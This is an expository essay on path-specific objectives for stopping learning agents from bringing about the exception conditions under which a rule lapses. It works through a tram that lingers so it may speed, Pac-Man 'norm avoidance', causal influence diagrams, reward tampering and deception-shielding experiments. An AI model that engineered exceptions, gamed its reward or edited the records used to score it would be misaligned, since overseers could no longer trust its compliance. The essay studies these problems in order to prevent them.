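# Path-specific objectives that ignore an agent's influence on exception conditions

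## Rules with exceptions, and agents that can bring the exception about

A path-specific objective scores an artificial agent's actions by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. AI safety researchers proposed it for "delicate" parts of an environment, which an agent could profit from influencing but its designers want it to leave alone. A typical example is the opinions of people who read the posts a recommender system shows them. The condition under which a rule lapses is another candidate. Many rules lapse in an emergency, after a delay, or when enough is at stake, and an agent that gains when a rule lapses has a reason to cause the emergency or the delay. A path-specific objective would score each action as if the condition had turned out the way it would have without the agent's influence, so the agent would not raise its score by bringing the condition about.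 Researchers have published the causal theory behind this idea, but nobody seems to have published or tested its extension to exceptions to moral rules.

### Constraints that give way

A moral constraint forbids a kind of act even when the act would do more good than harm. A common example is a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. Consequentialists judge a choice by the state of affairs it brings about, so they seem committed to letting the surgeon kill the one if the choice has no other relevant effects, though several have tried to avoid this conclusion. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong whatever good comes of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar form of deontology forbids breaking a constraint even to stop other people from breaking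 the same constraint more often. On this view, each agent must keep the norm, but no one is required to maximise how often it is kept overall.

Few people can hold on to this as the numbers grow. Many who would stop the surgeon when five patients are at stake become less sure when it is five thousand people, or a city. Threshold deontology allows for such cases by holding that a constraint binds only until keeping it would have bad enough consequences. Some defenders fix the threshold at a set amount of harm. Others let it rise with the gravity of the act, so that far more must be at stake before one may kill a person than before one may punch him. Critics object that any figure looks arbitrary. Defenders tend to set the threshold for the worst acts so high that hardly any real decision would reach it, so in practice the view differs little from an absolute ban on those acts.

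That last reassurance assumes that the agent does not influence the stakes. An exception condition is a circumstance in which a rule that normally binds the agent no longer does, and threshold deontology in effect attaches one to every constraint. But an agent may be able to bring that circumstance about. For example, a security service that may torture a suspect only when a bomb threatens thousands of people could let a small plot grow until it threatens that many, and then torture a suspect while still following the letter of its rule.

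Many deontologists hold that the wrongness of an act depends on what the agent intends, as an end or as a means. They would object that the service intends the danger as a means of getting permission. But that verdict comes from a different part of the theory than the constraint and its threshold, so a program that contains only those two will not produce it.

Everyday rules have exceptions with the same structure. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the examples of a driver who must not go through a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe, and of a parent who ought to break the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Neufeld adds a theorem prover that checks whether the rules forbid each action, and the agent is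 punished if they do. There is no punishment when an exception overrides the prohibition, which is plainly right for the parent. But Neufeld notes that an agent may itself have caused a situation in which it cannot obey every norm, and that one might then want to punish it whatever it does next. Neufeld leaves the problem of distinguishing such an agent from the parent to later research.

### Dogs in lockdown, ghosts in a maze

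In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for deliberately triggering an exception to a rule in order to escape the rule without violating it. The formal definition depends on who caused the exception and whether there was a compliant way to reach the goal. Alcaraz gives a human example from the COVID-19 lockdowns, when people had to stay at home but could go out to walk a dog, and attributes part of the worldwide rise in dog adoptions to people who wanted a way round the restrictions.

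There is better evidence that dog adoptions rose during the pandemic than that people adopted dogs to exploit a loophole. *Interactions between Humans and Dogs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that adoption rates rose significantly as isolation tightened, while the abandonment rate did not change. *Is UK Puppy Purchasing Suffering a Long COVID Effect?* points to more acquisitions in Israel and Australia, and to a surge in internet searches about dog adoption that peaked in April 2020. Loophole-seeking would explain these findings, but loneliness would explain them equally well, since animals do help people under stress.

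The example is useful partly because the motive is hard to read. Alcaraz points out that a person who owned the dog before lockdown, or who would have wanted one anyway, does nothing objectionable in walking it. Two neighbours out with their dogs may differ only in why they have them. A law against adopting dogs in bad faith would be hopeless to enforce and would probably catch genuine dog lovers. Alcaraz thinks that designers can ask more of artificial agents, which have no rights that a stricter standard would infringe and cannot lie about their aims. One might add that a designer who wrote the agent's objective can inspect it to see whether it rewards the agent for making the exception come true, whereas nobody can inspect a neighbour's motives in this way.

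The machine case comes from the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating food pellets and dodging ghosts. A special pellet makes the ghosts temporarily "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. Researchers who want to teach rules to learning agents often use a "vegan" Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts even though doing so still earns points. Alcaraz describes a version with one exception, which allows Pac-Man to eat an orange ghost that is next to it in order to protect itself. The rule's author meant this as a last resort, but an agent that learns from points has an incentive to approach orange ghosts so that it is allowed to eat them.

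That version shows where the incentive lies, but the experiments that Alcaraz cites for it tested other exceptions, and their results are messier. In those experiments, a supervising program blocked any move that would eat a ghost, unless every available move broke the rules, as could happen when ghosts surrounded Pac-Man. One set of rules also lifted the ban for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Over 1,000 games under those rules, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times, markedly more often than under the plain ban, and ate 97 ghosts. The experimenters attributed the increase to learning: the extra ghosts earned extra points, which trained Pac-Man to enter positions where it could not avoid eating the first one more and more often. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone do not establish it. Pac-Man also had to break the ban to trigger this exception, whereas a Pac-Man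 that moves close to an orange ghost breaks no rule at any stage.

Other Pac-Man experiments show that agents use the permissions they have, but not that they act to obtain them. When Neufeld gave a rule-trained Pac-Man an unconditional permission to eat the ghost, its average rose from 0.142 ghosts a game to 0.851, the same as for an agent with no rules. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks on a larger maze and allowed them to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. One type of network learned the distinction very well, eating about 1.9 blue ghosts a game and only about 0.05 orange ones. In both experiments the permission held at all times, so the agent had no exception condition to bring about.

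*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives closer evidence that agents choose their circumstances according to how a rule rewards them. In one experiment, a merchant in a game gathered goods, carried them to market and was rewarded for complying with its norms. A conditional norm counts as satisfied whenever its condition is absent, so the merchant collected the reward on every step where the norm did not apply. It prolonged its runs and got stuck in cycles. Penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance fixed this problem, but it still gives an agent a strong reason to bring about an exception that switches off the penalty.

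### A tram that may speed when it is late

One of Alcaraz's test cases is an autonomous tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The policy that maximises reward is to wait at a stop for more passengers, fall behind, and then speed to make up the time. If the tram left the stop on time, it would arrive on time without speeding, but it would carry fewer passengers and earn a lower reward.

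In the published case, waiting has value in itself because the extra passengers count. An invented variant, with invented numbers, removes that value, so the only reason to be late is that late trams may speed. At a single stop, the tram's controller either departs on time or lingers. Completing the run earns 10 points. Lingering loses 1 point and always makes the tram late. On one run in ten, a signal fault makes the tram late even if it departs on time, and the controller learns of the fault only after choosing. A late tram always speeds, which earns 6 points, while a punctual tram keeps to the limit. For now, lateness has no other effect on the score.

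If the tram departs on time, it gets 10 points for the run and, with probability 0.1, another 6 for speeding after a fault, so its expected score is 10.6. If it lingers, it gets 10, loses 1 and gains 6 every time, so its expected score is 15.

| | Late trams may speed | No tram may ever speed |
|---|---|---|
| Depart on time | 10.6 | 10 |
| Linger | 15 | 9 |

A controller that maximises the ordinary score lingers on every run. Over a hundred runs it speeds a hundred times, whereas a tram that left promptly would speed about ten times. The controller never breaks the rule, but the speed limit no longer constrains it.

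This result does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. If the tram lingers, its chance of being allowed to speed rises from 0.1 to 1, which adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points in expectation. Lingering is therefore worthwhile whenever it loses the tram fewer than 5.4 points. The incentive is stronger when faults are rare, because the tram gains more by producing an exception that seldom arises by itself. For the same reason, a threshold that almost no natural emergency would reach gives the strongest incentive to an agent that can create an emergency severe enough to reach it.

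The crude remedy is to abolish the exception. The right-hand column of the table shows that departing on time then beats lingering by a point. However, this also loses the 0.6 points that the exception added, on average, to honest runs. That average loss is small for the tram, but it falls entirely on the runs with a real fault, which the exception was written for. Each of those runs drops from 16 points to 10. For the parent with the dying child, the corresponding loss would be intolerable.

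A designer could instead fine the tram for lingering. The fine would have to exceed 4.4 points, the difference between 15 and 10.6. To set it, the designer would need to know what speeding is worth and how common faults are, and would have to revise it when either changed. The fine would also penalize a tram that lingered for a good reason, such as letting a passenger with a pushchair get on.

The designer wants the tram to leave on time and to speed after real faults. The tram can do this and earn 10.6, but the ordinary score ranks another behavior higher.

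### Causal diagrams and the incentive to control

A causal graph, which uses arrows to show what affects what, makes it possible to say precisely what is wrong with the ordinary score. In the tram's graph, arrows run from the decision $D$ (1 for lingering, 0 for departing on time) and the signal fault $F$ to the exception variable $E$, which records whether the tram is late. An arrow runs from $E$ to the permission variable $P$, which records whether the tram may speed, and another runs from $P$ to the score, or utility, $U$. An arrow also runs directly from $D$ to $U$, because lingering lowers the score by one point whatever else happens.

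Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build on a fuller version of such graphs, the structural causal model of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable gets a function that fixes its value from the variables with arrows into it, together with a random term from outside the model. All the chance in the model sits in these outside terms. For the tram, only the fault involves any chance, and the other functions are short:

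- $E = 1$ if $D = 1$ or $F = 1$, and otherwise $E = 0$;
- $P = E$;
- $U = 10 - D + 6P$.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the function that would normally determine it. Someone who sees that the tram is late learns that it lingered or met a fault, but someone who intervenes to make $E = 1$, perhaps by putting the station clock forward, learns nothing about either cause, because the intervention removes the arrows into $E$. $E$ still affects $P$ and $U$ as usual.

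A counterfactual value is the value a variable would have had if the agent had acted differently in the same circumstances, which in the model means with the same outside terms. Suppose the tram lingered on a day when the signals worked. The tram was late, but the counterfactual value of $E$, had it departed on time, is 0. On a day with a signal fault, the counterfactual value is 1, because the tram would have been late anyway. Counterfactual values therefore show which days had real faults, while assigning the average of 0.1 to every day would not.

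Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, we can ask what the score would be if the tram lingered and lost a point for lingering, but its lateness was what it would have been if the tram had left on time. No actual run combines these on a day without a fault, but we can still calculate the score from the functions. It is $10 - 1 + 6F$, or 9.6 on average.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision nodes, which the agent sets, utility nodes, which it tries to maximise, and other nodes that describe the structure of the environment. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. No function determines the decision until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing based on what it observes. Economists and engineers first used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do once it has been trained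 to maximise a given objective.

Their central notion for present purposes is the instrumental control incentive, an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If it makes a difference to the agent's utility what the first copy does, there is an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In symbols, writing $E_d$ for the value lateness would take under decision $d$, and $U_{E_d}$ for the utility when lateness takes that value and everything else follows the agent's policy, the incentive exists if for some $d$, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

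$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{E_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

The general definition also conditions on what the agent observes before deciding, but the tram observes nothing relevant. Its optimal policy is to linger, which has an expected utility of 15. If the first copy of the decision is to depart on time and the second is still to linger, the expected utility is 9.6, which is the nested counterfactual above. Because the two values differ, the tram has an instrumental control incentive on its own lateness, and 5.4 points of its expected utility depend on that lateness.

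One can often spot such an incentive without arithmetic. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path, which follows the arrows forward, leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The tram's diagram contains the path $D \to E \to P \to U$, so it admits incentives on lateness and permission. It admits none on the signal fault because, although the tram would gain from more faults, no arrow leads from its decision to the signals. Similarly, the gardener in the working group's example, Mr Jones, would gain from choosing the weather, but no arrow leads to it from his lawn sprinkler. The test requires an accurate diagram. If the controller could tamper with the signals, the diagram would need an arrow from the decision to the signal fault, and it would then admit an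 incentive on the fault.

The graphical criterion also has limits that matter for exceptions. A graph "admits" an incentive if some choice of functions and probabilities consistent with its arrows produces one. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, while a path shows only that there could be one. The graph doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the penalty for lingering were 7 points instead of 1. The tram would depart, because it would score 10.6 by departing and only 9 by lingering. By the definition, there would still be an incentive on lateness, because the tram would score 16 if it could become late without a penalty. A way of becoming late with a small enough penalty would bring the old behaviour back.

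The definition also excludes side effects. Suppose the tram lingers only because boarding passengers add more to its score than the delay subtracts, and being late has no effect on the score. Lingering still makes the tram late every time, but there is no instrumental control incentive on lateness because the tram gains nothing from being late. Removing an agent's reason to influence an exception condition therefore does not necessarily stop the influence.

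Abolishing the exception deletes the arrow from $E$ to $P$ in the diagram. This removes the path from the decision through lateness to the score, and with it the incentive, but it also removes the path by which a real fault gave the tram permission to speed. The designer needs an objective in which the fault still counts towards that permission but the tram's own decision does not.

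## How the objective is built and what it changes

Pearl (2013, first published in 2001) works through the same kind of problem in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, with a drug instead of a tram. The drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache, for which they tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer hopes to eliminate the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective.

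The manufacturer has to imagine patients who take the drug but have only the headaches they would have had without it. Pearl describes this as deactivating the path from the drug to the headache. Setting the headache to zero, as if no one had headaches, would give the wrong answer because people also get headaches that the drug didn't cause, and they would still take aspirin for those. The tram's designer likewise wants a score that counts the tram as late only if it would have been late anyway.

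### Effects along chosen paths

Pearl's definition works for any set of paths in a causal model. Let $X$ be the cause, $Y$ the outcome, and $u$ the circumstances of the individual case, meaning all the outside terms. The cause changes from a reference value $x^*$, such as not taking the drug, to a new value $x$, such as taking it. We then choose the set of arrows, $g$, along which the effect of this change may travel.

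Call the variables with arrows into a given variable its parents. The definition changes what the parents pass on to that variable's function, $f_i$. A parent whose arrow belongs to $g$ passes on its new value. Any other parent passes on the value it would have had, in the same circumstances, if the cause had stayed at $x^*$. Each function therefore becomes

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\, pa_i^*(\bar g),\, u\big),$$

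where $pa_i(g)$ stands for the parents that $g$ links to the variable, $\bar g$ for the arrows left out of $g$, and the star on $pa_i^*$ for values under $x^*$. The path-specific effect is the value of $Y$ in this modified model when $X = x$, minus the value of $Y$ when $X = x^*$.

For the tram, departing on time is the reference and lingering is the change. Lingering raises the expected score from 10.6 to 15, so its total effect is 4.4 points. Counting only the direct arrow from the decision to the score gives the nested counterfactual score of 9.6, so the effect along this path is −1. The effect through lateness alone is 5.4, because a tram that left on time but was still late on every run would score 16. The two effects add up to 4.4 only because the delay and the speeding bonus do not interact in this score. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total in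 general.

American courts reason in a similar way about discrimination. In a 1996 ruling that Pearl quotes, the court's test was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. An applicant's sex may affect the decision by affecting her qualifications, but a court that follows this test ignores that path.

### From an effect to an objective

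Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned Pearl's measure into an objective an agent can maximise. They divide the agent's environment into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately acting on it could easily do harm. Users' political beliefs may qualify, since few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender system should produce. The reward may depend on both parts, and each part may influence the other over time.

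To score an action $a$, the designer needs a set of arrows that count, $G'$, and a default action $\bar a$ to compare it with. The designer also needs a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, and Farquhar and colleagues use the one that the agent currently expects to follow. Filling in the later actions turns a long series of decisions into a single decision, which is the case that the theorem about control incentives covers. The path-specific objective is then the path-specific effect, on the total utility $\mathcal{U}$, of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$:

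$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \epsilon).$$

Here $SE$ is Pearl's path-specific effect and $\epsilon$ stands for the outside terms.

Their Proposition 1 applies this to the case where the designer wants to protect the delicate state. The designer first deletes the arrows into $Z$, at the current step and every later one, that come from the agent's actions or from the robust state. If the designer deleted only the arrows from the actions, the agent could still change the robust state at one step and let that change the delicate state at the next. For example, a tram that could not make itself late directly might still do so by letting a crowd build up on the platform.

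With those arrows gone, $Z$ needs a value from somewhere. The designer gives it the value $Z_{\bar a}$ that it would have had under the default action, in the same circumstances. Whatever would have happened to the delicate state without the agent's influence still happens in the calculation. Everything else follows the ordinary functions. The action has its usual effects on the robust state, and the reward depends on the robust state as it is and the delicate state as it would have been. The objective comes to

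$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\epsilon),$$

up to a constant. The constant is there because a path-specific effect subtracts the utility of the default action. That utility is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. In the tram's case the two effects are 0 for departing and −1 for lingering, and adding back 10.6 gives scores of 10.6 and 9.6.

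An agent that maximises this objective in the real environment makes the same choices as one that maximises ordinary utility in an altered environment, where no path leads from its action to the delicate state. The diagram of the altered environment is therefore the one to inspect for incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that a missing path rules out an incentive. If no directed path leads from the decision to a variable, then for any setting of the outside terms, the variable has the same value under every decision. Replacing its value with the one it would have had under another decision changes nothing, so the two expectations in the definition of an instrumental control incentive are equal, and there is no incentive.

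This only works if the agent can't influence the substituted value, so Farquhar and colleagues require that the estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. If the tram company worked out whether a tram would have been late from a log that the controller could edit, the controller would gain by editing the log. The designer would have moved the incentive to the log instead of removing it.

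The proof also concerns a diagram, and the same system can be diagrammed in different ways. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the reward as the agent's goal, it admits an incentive on the future state of the environment. If it treats the estimate as the goal, influence on the future becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The system and any harm it does are the same under both diagrams. With a path-specific objective, the designer changes what training rewards, not just how a node is labelled. But the guarantee is for an agent that is optimal under the new objective, and imperfect training may produce an agent that isn't.

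Farquhar and colleagues suggest thinking of the resulting agent as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state. That seems to answer the deontologists' complaint about the security service, which intends the danger as a means. But *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. The same paper proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path therefore rules out the intention too, provided the agent has the diagram right. Carey points out that intention depends on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thought it could still benefit from the delicate state might try to do so.

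### The tram's new score

Farquhar and colleagues discuss preferences, market prices and the machinery that delivers an agent's reward, but they do not consider conditions under which a rule lapses. Replacing their delicate state $Z$ with the exception variable $E$ therefore goes beyond their paper.

Proposition 1 still holds if $Z$ is an exception condition, since its proof uses only the arrows and never the fact that $Z$ is delicate. It is more debatable whether an exception condition is delicate. An agent can certainly manipulate one, but it is less clear that designers would struggle to write a reward for it, because a tram company could take off points for lateness. However, Farquhar and colleagues also count a matter as hard to reward when designers choose to leave it out of the agent's role, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.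 Whether a rule currently binds seems a good candidate, since the agent should take the answer as given and act on it.

With punctual departure as the default action, the counterfactual value of $E$ is simply $F$. The rest of the tram's model stays as it was, and the score becomes

$$U = 10 - D + 6F.$$

| | Signals work (9 runs in 10) | Signal fault (1 run in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depart on time | 10 | 16 | 10.6 |
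| Linger, ordinary score | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Linger, path-specific score | 9 | 15 | 9.6 |

The two ways of scoring a lingering tram differ only on days when the signals work. On those days the tram is late because it lingered, so the path-specific score gives it no credit for speeding afterward. On days with a signal fault, the tram would have been late anyway, so it keeps the 6 points. Departing on time now scores one point more than lingering.

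A tram that departs on time still speeds after a real fault and still earns 16 points when it does. The designer has changed only the credit for using the exception, leaving the rule and the exception as they were.

The result does not depend on the numbers either. If speeding is worth $v$ points and faults occur with probability $q$, departing scores $10 + qv$ and lingering scores $9 + qv$. The difference is always the one point lost to the delay. The designer no longer needs to know $v$ or $q$, which would be necessary to set a fine for lingering. However, the designer does need to know whether the tram would have been late anyway on the run in question, and that can be harder to determine than the size of a fine.

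### Penalties, constants and absolute rules

A penalty for causing the exception is equivalent to the path-specific objective at exactly one size. Suppose the designer subtracts $k$ points from the ordinary score whenever the tram is late but would have been on time if it had departed promptly. A lingering tram loses these points on nine runs in ten, so it scores $15 - 0.9k$ on average. If $k$ is 6, the value of speeding, the average is 9.6, the same as the path-specific score.

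A penalty of any other size leaves the tram with an extra incentive either to be late or to avoid being late. Suppose a passenger with a pushchair is hurrying towards the stop, and waiting for them would add $w$ points. Waiting directly loses the tram 1 point, so it should wait if $w$ is more than 1, and under the path-specific objective it does. With a penalty of 5, it waits if $w$ is more than 0.1, because the remaining incentive to be late offsets most of the direct loss. With a penalty of 20, it waits only if $w$ is more than 13.6.

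Impact measures penalize an agent for moving a variable away from some baseline. Carey points out that such a penalty adds an arrow from the variable to the utility, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to hold the variable near its baseline, even if it had no reason to care about the variable before. In their tutorial slides, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) say that an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while one with a path-specific objective doesn't try to cause it.

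Carey thinks the choice between a path-specific objective and an impact measure depends on the problem. A path-specific objective can remove a recommender system's incentive to manipulate its users while leaving them free to develop new interests. But users may also drift into extremism because of what politically motivated people post, and designers who want the system to resist that drift should use an impact measure. The same applies to exceptions. A path-specific objective that ignores lateness gives the tram no incentive to make itself late or to be punctual, so a company that wants its trams to counteract delays has to reward punctuality in some other way.

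Holding the exception variable constant is different from using its counterfactual value. In a simple example, the tram leaves on time and then decides whether to speed, earning points for speeding only when it is scored as late. If the designer fixes $E$ at 0 on every run, speeding after a real fault earns nothing, so the tram has no reason to make up the time. If the designer fixes $E$ at 1, speeding always earns 6 points, so the speed limit has no effect. These two settings correspond to giving nobody a headache and giving everybody one. The counterfactual value is 1 on days with a fault and 0 on other days, so the tram gains by speeding only on days with a fault.

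One could also ask the tram to keep its actual lateness constant, instead of holding lateness constant only in the score. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly distinguish their proposal from this idea too. An agent with this task would have to counteract signal faults as well as avoid causing delays, and the exception would matter to it even more.

An absolute speed limit also makes the tram leave on time, but it does so by banning speeding even after a real fault, when the path-specific objective still allows it.

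### Barging past a bystander

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small invented environment structured like an exception. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent goes the long way round, the ice cream melts before it arrives and the reward is only 1. The short way would get the agent there in time for a reward of 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. The agent can barge the person into the water, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way.

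| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person ends up in the river, reward 0 | not needed |

The person's position is the delicate state. It determines whether the short route is open, much as lateness determines whether the tram may speed, except that the person physically blocks the route, while the tram is limited by a rule.

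A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. To judge the behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues computed a corrected return that subtracts 11 points for barging, which gives the standard agent −1. The agents never see the corrected return. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could just put the penalty into the reward in a case this simple, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty down.

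The path-specific agent uses a simple version of the objective that fixes the person's position at its current value, which is "on the path" when the agent starts. With the position fixed, barging opens nothing, and the short way is worth zero. The long way is worth 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1 on both the ordinary and the corrected return. The low ordinary return is deliberate, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about and the agent that collects the most reward therefore behaves worst.

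They then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocked the person into the river without choosing to. After that, the person's current position was "in the river", and the agent deliberately took the short way.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
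| Path-specific, 10% random actions | takes the long way unless an accident opens the short one | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The clumsy agent's ordinary return is higher because each of its rare accidents yields 10. Its corrected return is slightly lower because that measure penalizes accidental barging as much as deliberate barging. After an accident, though, the short way is the agent's best option by either measure. It gives a corrected return of −1, compared with −10 for the long way.

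Farquhar and colleagues say that in many cases this is what people want, because the agent adapts to its circumstances without creating them for its own ends. For example, a parent whose careless driving has injured a child should still speed to the hospital. The barging agent is less appealing, because it leaves a person in the river and goes to get an ice cream. The payoffs don't reward pulling the person out, and removing the incentive to push people in gives the agent no reason to help them.

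A tram might behave like the clumsy agent. If a glitch kept it at the stop and its controller then made a new decision from the current state, the controller would treat the lateness as given, and the tram would speed. If the controller instead kept computing what would have happened had the tram left on time, it would get no credit for speeding that day. The definition permits both, so the choice of default can determine whether the tram speeds.

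The experiment is modest evidence because, with three actions and known payoffs, one can work out the result on paper. Farquhar and colleagues offer the experiment as an illustration of the mechanism. They also ran a larger simulation of a recommender system, in which removing the incentive reduced the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it.

### Relatives and later uses

Ignoring a channel of influence is an older idea than the 2022 paper, which lists several earlier proposals as special cases. In 2016 Taylor suggested that an agent could maximise a quantity while ignoring its effect through some channel, mostly for one-step decisions. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those preferences. Others had agents learn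 their goals from what would have happened if the agents had not interfered. Farquhar and colleagues added a common definition and addressed many-step problems in which the delicate and robust parts of the environment affect each other.

Other researchers have directly tested the method at least once since Farquhar and colleagues published it. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built two simple games in which an agent could gain by deceiving, and removed the paths that made deception worthwhile. They compared this with shielding, in which a monitor replaces unsafe policies with a safe one. Both methods prevented deception, but shielding tended to earn more reward. This favours shielding where a monitor can recognise the bad policy. That may be difficult with exceptions, because a tram delayed on purpose looks much like one delayed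 by accident once both are moving.

A brief search found no uses of the objective in 2025 or 2026, including with language models. The most similar recent method is *MONA* (2025), or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It uses the same graphical criterion to prove that, when its agent takes an action, the agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. A tram trained this way would not linger so that it could speed afterwards, unless the approval signal rewarded it for doing so. But *MONA* removes the incentive to influence everything later, including things that designers may want the agent to plan for, while a path-specific objective removes it only for the variable they choose to protect.

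## Choosing what would have happened without the agent

The tram's designer could easily choose a default because the tram had only two options and the timetable required one. Other agents act many times a day with no timetable to follow. For them, "without the agent's influence" could mean that the agent did nothing, that it did its job properly, that nobody ever switched it on, or that the exception condition took its usual course. These readings can give different values of the exception variable in the same circumstances, so the choice between them can determine whether a rule applies.

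### A trusted policy, a forecast or a frozen value

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the value a delicate variable would have had $n$ steps from now. In their notation, $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the current robust and delicate states, and $\sim$ means that the value is drawn at random from the distribution written after it.

| Default | Value used in the score | What the designer must know |
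|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy $\bar\pi$ | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | how the whole system would respond to that policy |
| Natural course | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | how the variable usually changes |
| Frozen value | $\bar z = z_t$ | the variable's present value |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and treat the other two as heuristics for designers who can't simulate the system well enough. In their recommender simulation, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts. The trusted policy, which in this case recommended topics at random, did slightly better than the others. These results are weak evidence about exceptions, because the users' preferences changed gradually, whereas an emergency can begin suddenly.

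For the tram, using a trusted policy requires a model of how passengers, dispatchers and other trams would have responded to a punctual departure. Even with a perfect model, this approach can miss real exceptions. Suppose a dispatcher diverts the tram onto another line, where a fault delays it. The tram would have been on time on its usual line, so the speed limit still applies in the score, even though the delay is real and the tram only followed instructions.

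Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn of a similar error. In one example, an agent's reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks, and a user will change this to diamonds if the agent visits. To stop the agent from tampering with the reward function, they score the agent by the function it would have had under a safe default policy. If that policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent collects diamonds. If the policy is to stand still, the user would never have corrected the function, so the agent keeps collecting rocks even after the user actually corrects it.

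They also find that such an agent can still have a reason to gather information about the counterfactual value. A tram might check the signals, which is harmless, but a security service might have a reason to interrogate people to find out whether a plot would have grown without the service's involvement.

The company needs only records to forecast the natural course of lateness. They might show that one tram in ten runs late, and more in snow. But the forecast will be wrong if the records come from trams that were already exploiting the exception. If half of the past trams lingered, 55% of the recorded runs were late instead of 10%, and the company would count the extra lateness as natural.

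Freezing the variable at its present value requires the least knowledge, and the barging agent in the ice-cream experiment used this default. It suits variables that seldom change, but it handles emergencies badly because an emergency changes the variable. A tram that is on time plans as if it will stay on time, so it can't prepare for a fault that it can predict, and once the fault has made it late, it plans as if it will always be late.

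Everitt and colleagues analyse this kind of inconsistency in agents that judge the future by their present reward function. An agent that foresees a change in the function has a reason to prevent it, since its later self would otherwise work towards something else. With exceptions, an agent in a real emergency might similarly want to prolong the emergency so that its later self would keep using the permission. The path-specific objective avoids this because the designer also uses the frozen value in place of the real one when predicting the agent's later actions, so prolonging the emergency has no effect in that calculation.

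### The agent's own behaviour as the default

Whichever default the designer picks, the held value must not depend on the action being scored. Farquhar and colleagues add that it should not depend on the agent's current policy either, because if it did, the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges would no longer apply.

An earlier proposal breaks this second condition on purpose. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent's own behaviour supplies the default. Let $A$ be the action, $B$ the variable whose influence the agent should ignore, and $C$ the outcome. If $d$ and $d'$ are probability distributions over actions, define

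$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)),$$

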